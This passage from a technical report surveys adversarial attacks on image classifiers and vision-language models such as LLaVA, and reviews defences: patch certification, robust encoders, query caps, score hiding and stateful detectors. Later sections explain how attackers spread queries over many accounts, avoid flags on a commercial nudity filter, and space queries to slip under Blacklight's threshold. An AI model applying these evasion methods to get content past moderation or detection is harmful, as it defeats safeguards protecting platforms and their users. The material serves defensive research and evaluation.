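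Later work showed that a defence against patches can keep the surrounding scene. PatchCleanser masks different parts of the image and runs an ordinary classifier on each masked copy. At least one mask hides the whole patch, and a second round of masking resolves any disagreement between the predictions. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser achieves 83.9% clean and 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet for 2% patches, compared with 54.6% and 26.0% for PatchGuard. PatchCleanser needs more computing time because it runs the classifier many times per image. *PatchCURE* (2023) combines small and large receptive fields so that defenders can trade off certified robustness, clean accuracy and speed. *MRCert* (2026) still uses small fields, building on PatchCURE's small-field transformer.

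PatchCleanser works only if the classifier can recognise partly covered objects. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports that, on German traffic signs with 2.4% patches, it certified 1.7% and 4.8% of images with two ordinarily trained networks. Training the networks on masked signs raised those figures to 53.5% and 60.0% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.4 points.

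These guarantees apply to one patch below a stated size. They don't cover faint changes to the whole picture, and Saha and colleagues' corner patch was about twice the size of the largest one in the table.

### Asking a vision-language model a question

A typical vision-language model has an image encoder, such as CLIP's, that turns the picture into a list of vectors. A language model then processes those vectors together with the text of the prompt. An attacker who controls only the picture can't change that text, so the text might help the model recover from an adversarial image.

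Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on LLaVA-1.5, BLIP2 and InstructBLIP. They built every perturbation against the image encoder alone, without using the language model or the user's question. For a picture of sheep, the attack pushed the encoder's output away from the text "a photo of a sheep".

The table shows LLaVA's accuracy under PGD with the usual budget of 8/255 and with 51/255, which leaves obvious marks on the picture.

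| Task | No attack | 8/255 | 51/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a caption that identifies the picture | 36.6% | 13.1% | 3.8% |
| Name the main object | 87.5% | 48.3% | 22.6% |
| Answer varied questions (VQA v2) | 78.4% | 64.4% | 51.2% |
| Say whether an object is present (POPE) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 59.0% |
| Answer science questions (ScienceQA) | 71.6% | 68.8% | 64.8% |

The attack seemed to matter less the more the prompt contained. Cui and colleagues' headline result is that accuracy on ScienceQA dropped by only 8.10%, while the image encoders' accuracy dropped by 99.73%. In their detailed results, the ScienceQA drop for the stronger attacks averages closer to 6%.

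Those two percentages come from different tasks. The encoders had to match pictures with captions, which is what the attack was designed to disrupt. The full models had to answer science questions, and Cui and colleagues say the text of those questions is often enough to find the answer. They give no score for the same questions without the pictures, so their results don't show how much the pictures contributed. Since the encoder's accuracy was close to zero and the answers were nearly unchanged, most answers probably never depended on the picture.

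The POPE results also look better than they are. The answer to half of POPE's questions is "yes", so guessing scores 50%. LLaVA's score fell from 85.6% to 59.0%, a relative drop of only 31%, but this removed three quarters of its advantage over guessing. InstructBLIP fell to 52.0% under one of the strong attacks.

Some of the resistance was real, but only for things the attacker had not targeted. After an attack on a photograph of a plane, LLaVA described it as a psychedelic pattern with Elmo figurines. It still answered correctly that the photograph was not taken at sunset and contained no seagull, but it got the colour of the plane wrong. Across VQA v2, accuracy fell most on questions about what an object, animal or room was.

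### When the prompt contains the answer

Cui and colleagues next added a one-sentence description of the correct object to the prompt and again asked the models to name the main object. LLaVA's accuracy at 8/255 rose from 48.3% to 73.6%. BLIP2's accuracy under one of the strong attacks rose from 2.4% to 98.4%, slightly higher than the 97.7% it scored with the same description and no attack.

A model that does better on an adversarial image than on a clean one is probably not using the image. Cui and colleagues suspect that BLIP2 repeated the object named in the description. In their illustration, the added text begins with "Sheep" and the right answer is "sheep". They didn't test a false description, but a model that copies the prompt would presumably copy that too.

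A real user doesn't know the right description in advance, so for a fixed list of classes, Cui and colleagues asked the model about each class separately, a method they call query decomposition. They described the class in the prompt, asked whether such an object was in the picture, and chose the class with the most confident answer. Each image had 20 candidate classes, the correct one and 19 others chosen at random.

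| LLaVA under PGD, 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, one open question | 87.5% | 48.3% | 45% |
| COCO, 20 separate questions | 98.4% | 65.3% | 34% |
| ImageNet, one open question | 28.1% | 10.3% | 63% |
| ImageNet, 20 separate questions | 90.6% | 58.5% | 35% |

The attack success rates can be calculated from the two accuracies. They fell on both datasets, and here the prompts as a group did not reveal which class was correct. But the short list of 20 candidates probably explains much of the gain. If an attack makes a terrier look like another breed of dog, the model can't choose that breed unless it is on the list. A fair test would use the same candidates for the open question. Covering all of ImageNet would also take 1,000 questions per picture. The attacker still knew nothing about the questions.

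### When the attacker knows the question

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) gave the attacker that knowledge. Their attack puts the actual question in the prompt and follows the gradient from the language model's answer back through the encoder to the pixels, which it changes to make the correct answer unlikely. A stronger version repeats this for several acceptable answers, then uses more precise arithmetic to attack the images that haven't yet fooled the model.

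The table compares the two studies on VQA v2 with the same budget of 8/255. All three rows use APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

| Attack on LLaVA-1.5 | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder only, question ignored (Cui and colleagues) | 78.4% | 67.4% |
| Whole model, question known (Malik and colleagues) | 75.5% | 26.3% |
| Whole model, question known, repeated attempts (Malik and colleagues) | 75.5% | 0% |

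The comparison isn't exact, because Malik and colleagues used a smaller language model, 100 attack steps instead of 20, and a sample of 500 images. But the difference is far too large to treat the first row as a measure of how well a question protects a model.

Which attacker is more realistic depends on the system. Someone who posts an altered photograph online can't know what people will ask about it. But a content filter may use the same question for every picture, and an attacker could guess or discover that question.

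Malik and colleagues also tried telling the model that the image might be, or definitely was, adversarially perturbed, or putting a random sentence or string of characters before the question. Such changes had helped in earlier tests with a weaker attack. Against the stronger attack, they improved captioning only marginally for a model with an ordinary encoder.

Adding random noise to the picture worked better, even when the attacker averaged over many noisy versions. Malik and colleagues say the noise does not protect against an adaptive attacker with full white-box access, and they recommend it only when the attacker doesn't know exactly what happens to the picture before the model processes it.

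### Replacing the image encoder

An attack has to get past the encoder, so several groups have used adversarial training to make the encoder more robust. FARE and Sim-CLIP briefly train CLIP's encoder this way while keeping its output close to the original. Developers can therefore put the new encoder into an existing model, but this constraint limits how far the encoder can change.

Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025), in *Robust-LLaVA*, instead trained LLaVA to work with the very large encoders that Wang and colleagues had adversarially trained on web-scale data. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches ones that people wrote and can exceed 100. Under the repeated attack at 4/255, LLaVA's score on COCO photographs was 3.6 with the ordinary encoder, 35.1 with FARE and 76.6 with the largest of the new encoders. On clean pictures, replacing the ordinary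 encoder with the largest new one lowered the caption score from 126.5 to 110.4 and accuracy on questions about writing in pictures from 44.1% to 24.3%.

The 2026 study reduced that drawback by using versions of the encoders without a final stage of ImageNet training. The table gives the study's averages over two captioning datasets and four sets of questions, with the repeated attack at 8/255.

| Image encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
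|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Sim-CLIP | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4% | 13.1% |
| Adversarially trained on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| Large-scale, with final ImageNet stage | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
| Large-scale, without that stage | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| The same, with the rest of LLaVA also adversarially trained | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

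The encoder in the last two rows is the same size as the ordinary CLIP encoder, so its advantage comes from training. Malik and colleagues credit adversarial training on a huge number of image-text pairs, because the encoder trained only on ImageNet did worse than FARE.

Adversarial training of the rest of the model helped only when the encoder was already robust. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, it lowered the clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8 and clean accuracy on questions from 54.5% to 36.5%, and the repeated attack still reduced both to zero. Retraining the robust encoder along with the rest of the model lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

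A robust encoder helps much more than any prompt did against a comparable attack, but even the best version in the table loses more than half its caption score and about two fifths of its correct answers at 8/255. These are also fairly small research models, with language models of about seven billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the commercial systems that Zhang and colleagues attacked in 2026.

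Malik and colleagues tried to combine the accuracy of ordinary CLIP with the robustness of one of the large robust encoders by giving the language model the output of both. The clean caption score on COCO rose from 110.4 with the robust encoder alone to 125.9 with both, but the score under a single attack at 4/255 fell from 93.2 to 18.1. The attacker needed to corrupt only the CLIP output, and the language model had no reliable way to filter it out.

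## Attacks that learn from a model's answers, and caps on queries

In the strongest tests of LLaVA, the attacker had the model's weights. Companies usually keep the weights of their commercial models secret, so an outsider has to send images and learn from the answers. A company can limit how many images each user sends and how much each answer reveals.

Query caps help most when the attacker wants one particular wrong label and can't see the model's scores. Otherwise, an attacker can often fool an undefended classifier within tens or hundreds of queries, and a cap low enough to prevent that would also block many ordinary users.

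### Estimating a gradient from pairs of answers

An attacker who sees the model's scores can use them to estimate a gradient. The simplest way is to query the model twice, once with one value in the image raised slightly and once with the same value lowered slightly from the original. The difference between the two scores shows how strongly the model responds to that value. A full gradient takes two queries per value, or 536,406 for a 299 × 299 colour image, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step.

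Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the values at once instead, in random directions. Their estimate of the gradient is

g = (1 / 2kσ) · Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

where P is the probability the model gives to the label the attacker wants. Each uᵢ is a random direction, made of one number from a bell curve for every value in the image. σ sets the size of the change, and k is the number of pairs.

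This made-up example uses four pixel values and simplifies directions to plus and minus signs. Changing the image by (+, −, +, −) gives a probability of 0.312 and the opposite change gives 0.308, a difference of 0.004. Changing it by (+, +, −, −) gives 0.309 and the opposite gives 0.311, a difference of −0.002. Multiplying each direction by its difference and adding the results gives (0.002, −0.006, 0.006, −0.002). The attacker therefore raises the first and third values and lowers the other two.

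Ilyas and colleagues used 25 pairs of queries for each gradient estimate. For a 299 × 299 image, the cosine of the angle between such an estimate and the true gradient is about √(25/268,203), or 0.01, so the two are nearly at right angles. The attack still works because the random part of each step hardly affects the score, while the small correct part adds up over many steps. With a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, it made the model give a randomly chosen wrong label to 99.2% of ImageNet pictures. It took a median of 11,550 queries, about 2% of what the simple method needs to estimate one gradient.

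### Whether more pixels cost more queries

The simple method needs 6,144 queries per gradient at 32 × 32 and 301,056 at 224 × 224. Using random directions doesn't avoid this difficulty for the attacker, because the same number of pairs of queries gives a less accurate estimate when the image has more values. This seems a strong argument for higher resolution, but an attacker who can change each value by up to a fixed amount also has more values to change.

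The linear classifiers from earlier in the report show how these effects combine. Suppose the attacker uses 2,000 queries for one gradient estimate, then changes every value by 8/255 in the estimated direction. The table gives the expected shift in a score whose typical size is 0.5.

| Linear classifier | Attacker tests every value separately | Attacker changes each 7 × 7 block as a unit |
|---|---|---|
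| 32 × 32, random weights | 0.7 | not applicable |
| 224 × 224, random weights | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 224 × 224, averages each 7 × 7 block | 0.1 | 0.7 |

With random weights, the estimate is about six times less accurate at 224 × 224, but a perfect attack would also shift the score seven times as far, so the two effects nearly cancel. Higher resolution protects the classifier that averages blocks only until the attacker applies the same change to every pixel in a block, which leaves 3,072 values to search, as in the small image.

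This calculation keeps the change per value fixed. If the L2 norm were fixed instead, every shift in the 224 × 224 rows would be one-seventh as large, and the attack would need more queries at higher resolution even with coarse patterns.

Coarse patterns may also miss weaknesses that depend on fine detail, as they seem to have done in Fort's test with two grids. Some query attacks therefore start with a coarse grid and refine it. Others search a compressed description of the image instead of its pixels, as in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026).

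### Trying random squares

An attacker can also do without a gradient estimate. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, start by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, in which each colour is either raised or lowered by the full budget. The attack then repeats three steps:

1. Pick a square at a random position and, for each colour, choose at random whether to raise or lower the whole square by the full budget.
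2. Query the model and compare the score of the correct label with that of the strongest wrong one.
3. Keep the change if the correct label has lost ground, and undo it otherwise.

The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule. On a 224 × 224 image they would shrink from about 50 pixels wide to about 3 over 10,000 queries.

The table gives results for ImageNet networks trained in the ordinary way, with a budget of about 13/255 and a limit of 10,000 queries. Any wrong label counted as a success.

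| Network | Attacks that failed | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |

A median of 1 means the stripes alone fooled VGG-16 on at least half of the images. On Inception v3, Bandits, an attack that estimates gradients, needed a median of 218 queries for the same task.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also measured how the shape of the changes affects the number of queries needed. When each step changed pixels scattered across the image, with a separate random sign for each value, the attack on ResNet-50 took 401 queries on average. Gathering the same number of pixels into a square cut the average to 153, and giving each colour in the square a single sign cut it further to 73. A convolutional network's first layer applies small square filters, and a solid square completely fills more of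 them than any other shape of the same area.

### When the answer is only a label

Many systems return a label without a score. Most small changes to an image don't change its label, so the attacker usually learns nothing from them. The Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) avoids this problem by starting from an image that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moving it towards the original photograph. Each step tries a random sideways move, then a small move towards the photograph, and keeps the result only if the label is still wrong. A targeted attack starts from a picture of the target class. In one example, a picture of a Dalmatian had turned into a clearly recognisable cat after about 10,000 queries, but the model still labelled it a Dalmatian.

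Finding the smallest possible change took about 1.2 million queries per image on ResNet-50, although a change people would hardly notice took far fewer. The attack wastes queries because failed moves provide little information.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used the failures too. Their attack first finds a point x almost exactly on the decision boundary, by repeatedly halving the gap between a correctly labelled image and a wrongly labelled one. It then tries B small random changes around that point and computes

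g = (1/B) · Σ φ(x + δuᵢ) · uᵢ

where δ is the size of each change and φ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. Near the boundary, about half of the changes give each result, so the average points roughly towards the wrong side. The attack takes a step that way, returns to the boundary closer to the original photograph, and repeats.

A later attack, RayS, combines labels with coarse patterns. It moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount, then reverses the direction within one rectangle at a time to see whether the decision boundary gets closer. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, compared RayS with HopSkipJump on an ImageNet ResNet-50. HopSkipJump needed 3,591 queries to bring the median change down to 8/255, while RayS needed 328.

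Recent summaries differ widely on how many queries an attack needs. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that label-only attacks often need up to tens of thousands. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, says in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that recent attacks typically need fewer than 1,000. Both can be right, since the count depends on the attacker's goal, the size of the change allowed and whether the attacker sees the model's scores.

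### How success falls with the number of queries

Chen and colleagues recorded how large a change HopSkipJump still needed after a given number of queries, which shows what a cap on total queries would do. The table gives the median changes, converted into steps of 1/255, so half of the images needed a smaller change than the figure shown. The networks were ordinary ResNets, and the ImageNet pictures were 224 × 224 pixels.

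| Images and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong label | 5.9 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, chosen label | 34 | 7.1 | 2.6 |
| ImageNet, any wrong label | 14.5 | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| ImageNet, chosen label | 84 | 56 | 23 |

For an attacker limited to 8/255 on ImageNet, a cap of 1,000 queries would stop more than half of untargeted attacks, but more than half would succeed under a cap of 5,000. Targeted attacks would mostly fail even with 20,000 queries. Chen and colleagues suspect that the number of queries needed depends partly on the input dimension. The table is consistent with this, but ImageNet also has 100 times as many classes as CIFAR-10, which could also affect the number of queries needed.

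A query cap is less effective against an attacker who exploits image shrinking, as Gao and colleagues did, and much less effective against Square Attack. Square Attack averaged 73 queries on ResNet-50, so at most 7.3% of its successful attacks can have needed more than 1,000, since a larger share would have raised the average. A total cap of 1,000 would therefore still let at least 92% of attacks succeed. For Inception v3, the same reasoning gives at least 80%.

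Unlike a cap on queries, robust training can make extra queries nearly useless. Andriushchenko and colleagues gave Square Attack up to a million queries per image against Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network for handwritten digits. The network still classified 88.25% of the images correctly, almost the same as under the best white-box attack.

### From a cap to a delay

Most real limits apply to each account over a period of time, so they delay an attack without ending it. The time needed is

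days = queries / (daily cap × number of accounts)

With a cap of 100 queries a day per account, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes 100 days from one account and one day from 100. Ali, Azad and colleagues write in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that researchers usually allow an attack 10,000 queries. The table applies the same cap to published median query counts for attacks on ImageNet classifiers, with times rounded up to whole days.

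| Attack and network | Attacker sees | Goal | Change allowed | Median queries | Days, 1 account | Days, 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, Inception v3 | All scores | Any wrong label | 13/255 | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| RayS, ResNet-50 | Label | Any wrong label | 8/255 | 328 | 4 | 1 |
| HopSkipJump, ResNet-50 | Label | Any wrong label | 8/255 | 3,591 | 36 | 1 |
| Ilyas and colleagues, Inception v3 | All scores | Chosen label | 13/255 | 11,550 | 116 | 2 |
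| Ilyas and colleagues, Inception v3 | Top label and its score | Chosen label | 13/255 | 49,624 | 497 | 5 |
| Ilyas and colleagues, Inception v3 | Label | Chosen label | 13/255 | 2.7 million | 27,000 | 270 |

The first attack would finish on the first day, before reaching the cap, while the last would take one account 74 years. These are medians, so half of the images take longer, but an attacker who can use any image that gets through can try several and give up on the difficult ones.

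An attacker can easily use extra accounts in parallel. The query pairs that Ilyas and colleagues need for one gradient estimate do not depend on each other, so different accounts can send them at the same time. The same is true of most HopSkipJump queries. The main obstacle is then the cost of opening or buying accounts. Accounts are harder to get from a provider that asks for a payment card or a verified phone number than from one that asks only for an email address.

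Rate limits meant only to keep a service running are much too loose to help. Chen and colleagues reported in 2019 that Google's image recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, 10,000 queries take under six minutes and 2.7 million take 25 hours. Price is not much of an obstacle either. Ilyas and colleagues reported that one commercial nudity detector cost $2.40 or more per thousand queries after the first 2,500. At $2.40, 10,000 queries would have cost about $18 and 2.7 million about $6,500.

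A provider also cannot count queries to a model that runs on the attacker's phone or car, unless the device enforces the limit.

### Returning less information

The last three rows of the table show how much scores helped the attacker in 2018. Hiding all scores except the top one raised the median number of queries about fourfold, and hiding every score raised it more than 200-fold. Without scores, Ilyas and colleagues added random noise to copies of the image and measured how often the model still gave the chosen label. This frequency stands in for a score, but each estimate takes 50 queries, and a gradient needs 50 estimates, or 2,500 queries.

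Hiding a model's confidence scores protects it less now that attacks such as RayS work well with labels alone. Showing only some of the scores may not protect much either. Google's image-labelling service returned only its top few labels, with confidence scores that did not add up to one. Ilyas and colleagues still made it label a photograph of skiers "dog" with 91% confidence, using a perturbation budget of about 26/255.

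A provider can also add random noise to the scores. In the four-pixel example, the first pair of scores differed by 0.004. If the noise in each score had a standard deviation of 0.01, the noise in the difference would have a standard deviation of about 0.014. To reduce that to 0.004, the attacker would have to repeat each query about 12 times and average the answers. Doubling the noise would quadruple the number of repeats. Rounding scores to two decimal places would also hide the difference, because 0.312 and 0.308 both become 0.31.

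An attacker can respond to noisy or rounded scores by making larger trial changes, which produce larger differences in the score, or by switching to a label-only attack. Noise or rounding that never changes the top label has no effect on a label-only attack.

Randomness applied to the image can also change the label. Brendel and colleagues noted that a random element in the model makes it much harder to estimate a gradient from scores, but they expected label-only attacks to be less affected. In Ali and colleagues' tests, randomly cropping and resizing each image reduced attack success by up to 26.5% when combined with a system that looks for suspiciously similar queries.

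### Making failed attempts expensive

Content filters offer another way to limit attackers. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter has to send versions of it that the filter catches, and each one may count against the account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore measure the cost of an attack as

cost = all queries × basic cost + flagged queries × extra cost

where a flagged query is one that the filter classifies as forbidden. In their ImageNet tests, they treated the correct label as forbidden. Between 50% and 84% of the queries in existing label-only attacks would have been flagged.

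They then redesigned several attacks to avoid flags. An attack often has to find the point on a line between two images where the label changes. Repeatedly halving the line finds this point among 10,000 positions with about 14 queries, but roughly half of those queries are flagged. Moving one position at a time from the harmless end takes up to 10,000 queries but triggers only one flag. Taking up to 100 large steps and then up to 100 small ones uses at most about 200 queries and triggers at most two flags.

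Debenedetti and colleagues tested RayS and their redesigned version of it on a commercial detector of nudity and other adult content, using 200 pictures. To reach a median change of 32/255, which is noticeable, ordinary RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of which were flagged. The redesigned version needed 311, but only 79 were flagged. Facebook's published rules at the time restricted an account for a day after seven violations. Under those rules, the attacker would need about 25 accounts with ordinary RayS and 12 with the redesigned version.

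The detector was harder to fool than the researchers' own models, probably because it accepted only ordinary image files, in which pixel values change in steps of 1/255. Many published attacks rely on much finer changes, so they may need more queries against real services than reported.

For attacks limited by L2, avoiding flags is a poor trade-off. The redesigned HopSkipJump reduced the number of flagged queries from 953 to about 610, but raised the number of harmless ones from about 800 to over a million. It therefore saves money only if a flagged query costs more than about 3,300 times as much as a harmless one. Debenedetti and colleagues guess that the real ratio on social media is between 1,000 and 10,000. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) builds on this work with a general method for untargeted attacks in which some queries cost more than others.

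Penalties of this kind only work where one of the answers is evidence of bad intent. They don't work for a service that names plants or reads road signs, because none of its labels is forbidden.

### What the limits cost honest users

A cap of 100 images a day would severely restrict many legitimate uses. Facebook let users put 1,000 photographs in one album, which would take ten days to process under such a cap. A camera that sends 30 frames a second would reach the cap in just over three seconds. But RayS's 328 queries are about a third of an album, so a provider cannot distinguish an attacker from a user uploading holiday photographs by the number of images alone. A provider can allow verified business customers more queries, but an attacker who steals or rents one of their accounts also gets the higher cap.

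Penalties for flagged queries also affect innocent users. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pictures, a user who uploads 1,000 of them will get about ten flags, more than the seven that led to a restriction on Facebook. Having a person review flags before any penalty would avoid some of these mistakes, but it takes staff time and gives the attacker longer to work.

Hiding scores or making them less precise removes information that customers use. A moderation team might publish pictures with high confidence scores and send those with low scores to a person, which it can't do with labels alone.

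### Official guidance

NIST lists three kinds of defence that have held up against adversarial examples: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. It does not list query limits. Randomised smoothing takes the model's most common answer over many noisy copies of an image, which makes it possible to prove that changes with a small L2 norm cannot alter the result. Formal verification proves similar guarantees by analysing the network itself.

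MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a regularly updated catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to counter them, does include query limits. The entry, reproduced in CIRCL's *mitre atlas course of action*, advises providers to limit "the total number and rate of queries a user can perform". ATLAS recommends this to limit or slow query attacks, make the model harder to copy, and stop users from running up computing costs. This doesn't conflict with NIST's list, because slowing an attack is a more modest aim than making the model robust.

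NIST also describes a case in which a cap would probably have made little difference. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among about 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, which can take only a few tries, instead of using optimisation methods like those in this section.

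## Detecting an attack from the similarity of its queries

Most of an attacker's queries are slightly altered copies of one picture, while someone uploading holiday photographs sends pictures of different things. A cap on queries doesn't take this difference into account. Stateful detection does, by storing past queries and raising an alarm when a new one resembles them too closely.

One early detector stopped every standard query attack in its designers' tests. Attacks adapted to the detector then raised success rates again, often above 80%. Newer detectors that examine many queries together have resisted those adapted attacks, but they need at least 15 queries to detect an attack, and some attacks finish in fewer. No detector of this kind can catch an attacker who builds the image using another model and sends it once.

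### The parts of a detector

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes the parts these systems share. A feature extractor turns each image into a short description, and a store keeps the descriptions of past queries. The system measures the distance from each new description to those in the store. If the distance is below a threshold, the system acts, usually by rejecting the query or banning the account.

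*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced the first detector that identifies an attack from the similarity of its queries. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) changed nearly every part of that detector.

| Part | Chen, Carlini and Wagner | Blacklight |
|---|---|---|
| Description of an image | 256 numbers from a trained network | 50 hashes of short runs of pixel values |
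| Store | One per account | One for all accounts |
| Comparison | Average distance to the 50 nearest past queries | Hashes in common with the closest past query |
| Alarm | Average distance below a threshold | More than 25 hashes in common |
| Action | Ban the account | Reject the query |

### One store per account

Raw pixel values are a poor basis for finding copies, because shifting a picture slightly changes many of them. Chen, Carlini and Wagner therefore trained a network, the encoder, to give similar descriptions to pictures that look alike. Each training step used two pairs of images. One pair was a picture a and an altered copy a′, which might be rotated, shifted, cropped or brightened. The other was two different pictures, b and c. The encoder E learned to minimise

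‖E(a) − E(a′)‖² + max(0, 10 − ‖E(b) − E(c)‖²)

The first term pulls the descriptions of copies together. The second pushes the descriptions of different pictures apart until their squared distance reaches 10.

If one user sent all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in random order, the threshold would flag 0.1% of them, or about 50. Each false alarm would ban an honest user, and Chen, Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that a real service may need a lower false-alarm rate.

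An attacker whose account is banned can open another and continue, so the table gives the average number of accounts an attacker would lose before succeeding. The perturbation budget was about 13/255, and every attack except the last one in the table had to produce a chosen label.

| Attack | Success | Queries | Accounts lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues' label-only attack | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
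| Boundary Attack | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| Ilyas and colleagues', with the brightness of each query changed at random | 55% | 13,500 | 264 |
| Ilyas and colleagues', with each query redrawn by a trained network | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Surrogate model trained on widely spaced queries | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

In the first three rows, the attacker lost an account about every 51 queries, which is the soonest that a detector comparing each query with 50 earlier ones can act. The redrawing network produced versions of each image whose encodings were less similar, so each account lasted about 138 queries. Against a simpler detector that compared raw pixels, the attacker would have lost only 12 accounts with the same attack.

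The unmodified attacks still succeeded every time, so the protection depends on how much an account costs. To avoid each alarm, an attacker with only one account would have to wait until the store deleted the old queries. If the store keeps queries for 100 hours, 97 waits take more than a year. Storage costs the provider little, since even a user who sent 1,800 images a minute for 100 hours would fill only 5.5 gigabytes, which cost about 14 cents a month in 2019.

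Newer attacks need far fewer accounts. Feng and colleagues ran standard attacks against the same detector and switched accounts when necessary. Square Attack needed two accounts on average, and SurFree, a label-only attack that does not estimate gradients, needed three. The Boundary Attack needed 14, compared with 288 in the original test. The difference is partly because these three attacks could aim for any wrong label, which is easier.

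### Hashed pieces and a shared store

Blacklight compares each query with past queries from all users, so switching accounts doesn't help the attacker. The comparison must be fast. Li, Shan and colleagues took 23 minutes to compare one 224 × 224 image with a million others pixel by pixel.

Blacklight compares hashes instead. A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length string that looks random. The same input always gives the same hash, but the slightest change gives a completely different one. A hash of the whole image would therefore find only exact copies, so Blacklight hashes many small pieces:

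1. It replaces each pixel value with the number of its bin, where each bin covers 50 neighbouring values. Most tiny changes disappear at this point.
2. It lays the values out in one long row and hashes every run of 20 neighbours, or 50 for ImageNet. Each hash includes a secret random value, so outsiders cannot compute it.
3. It keeps the 50 largest hashes as the image's fingerprint.
4. It raises an alarm if any stored fingerprint has more than 25 of the same hashes.

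This example uses images of eight values, runs of three values, and invented two-digit hashes. The fingerprint is the three largest hashes, and two matches set off the alarm.

| | First query | Second query |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 12, 60, 130, 133, 210, 215, 96, 30 | 17, 55, 138, 126, 204, 222, 104, 36 |
| Bins | 0, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 2, 0 |
| Runs of three | 012, 122, 224, 244, 441, 410 | 012, 122, 224, 244, 442, 420 |
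| Hashes | 38, 91, 17, 74, 85, 22 | 38, 91, 17, 74, 09, 56 |
| Fingerprint | 91, 85, 74 | 91, 74, 56 |

All eight pixel values differ, but only the seventh has moved to another bin, which changes two of the six runs. Both fingerprints still contain 91 and 74, so Blacklight raises an alarm. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,053 runs, and moving one value to another bin changes at most 20 of them.

Li, Shan and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image sets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It detected every attack before the attack succeeded. It usually needed no more than seven queries, though it needed between 19 and 48 on average to detect the Boundary Attack. When Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

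The table compares the two detectors on CIFAR-10 against an attacker with unlimited accounts. The ECO attack uses the model's scores but does not estimate gradients.

| Attack | Success against Chen, Carlini and Wagner's detector | Success against Blacklight |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, with scores | 97% | 0% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, label only | 85% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack | 82% | 0% |
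| ECO | 78% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 100% | 0% |

The older detector clears an account's stored queries after each alarm, so it can flag at most one query in 51, and the attacker receives answers to the rest. Blacklight flagged over 96% of the queries in every attack except the Boundary Attack, where it flagged 69%.

Blacklight's false-alarm rate on ordinary test images was below 0.1%. Each query's fingerprint consists of 50 hashes of 32 bytes each, so a million queries need 1.6 gigabytes of storage, compared with about 150 gigabytes for a million uncompressed 224 × 224 images. Blacklight can also delete its stored fingerprints every day. An attacker could stop at each rejection and resume after the next reset, but even the fastest attack would then take 1,092 days on CIFAR-10.

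### Queries just far enough apart

A rough calculation shows where Blacklight is vulnerable. If pixel values are spread evenly, changing one by c moves it into another bin with a probability of c/50. A run of w values then keeps its hash with a probability of

(1 − c/50)ʷ

Multiplying by 50 gives the approximate number of hashes that the two fingerprints have in common.

| Average change per value | Hashes in common, runs of 20 (CIFAR-10) | Hashes in common, runs of 50 (ImageNet) |
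|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 41 | 30 |
| 1/255 | 33 | 18 |
| 2/255 | 22 | 6 |
| 4/255 | 9 | 1 |
| 8/255 | 2 | 0 |

The alarm requires more than 25. Two queries that differ by 2/255 per value would therefore usually not set it off, and this difference is well within the attacker's usual limit of 8/255. Standard attacks set off the alarm because their queries are much closer together than they need to be. Ilyas and colleagues' attack makes trial changes of about 0.3/255 by default, and most steps of Square Attack leave most of the picture unchanged.

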